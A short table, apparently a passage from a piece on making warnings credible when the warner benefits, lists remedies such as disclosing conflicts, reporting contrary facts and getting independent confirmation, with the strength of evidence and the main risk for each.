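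| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that you benefit | Weak: an experiment on opinions of companies | You reveal a motive that people hadn't noticed |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Mixed: many experiments, some of which backfired | Advisers exaggerate more, and listeners discount too little |
| Report facts that weaken your case | Fairly good for trust, but mostly from vaccine messages | Fewer people act on this warning |
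| Give a numerical range | Good for official statistics, with some evidence of later benefits | The range is vague or doesn't match the evidence |
| Give up the profit from the warning | Good in theory, with only indirect tests | People see it as publicity or a sign of worse trouble |
| Get independent confirmation | Good in theory, with some support from related experiments | The second source has ties to you or repeats your claims |
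| Fix the rules for warning in advance | Weak: mostly reasoning and past cases | Breaking the rule looks worse than never having had one |
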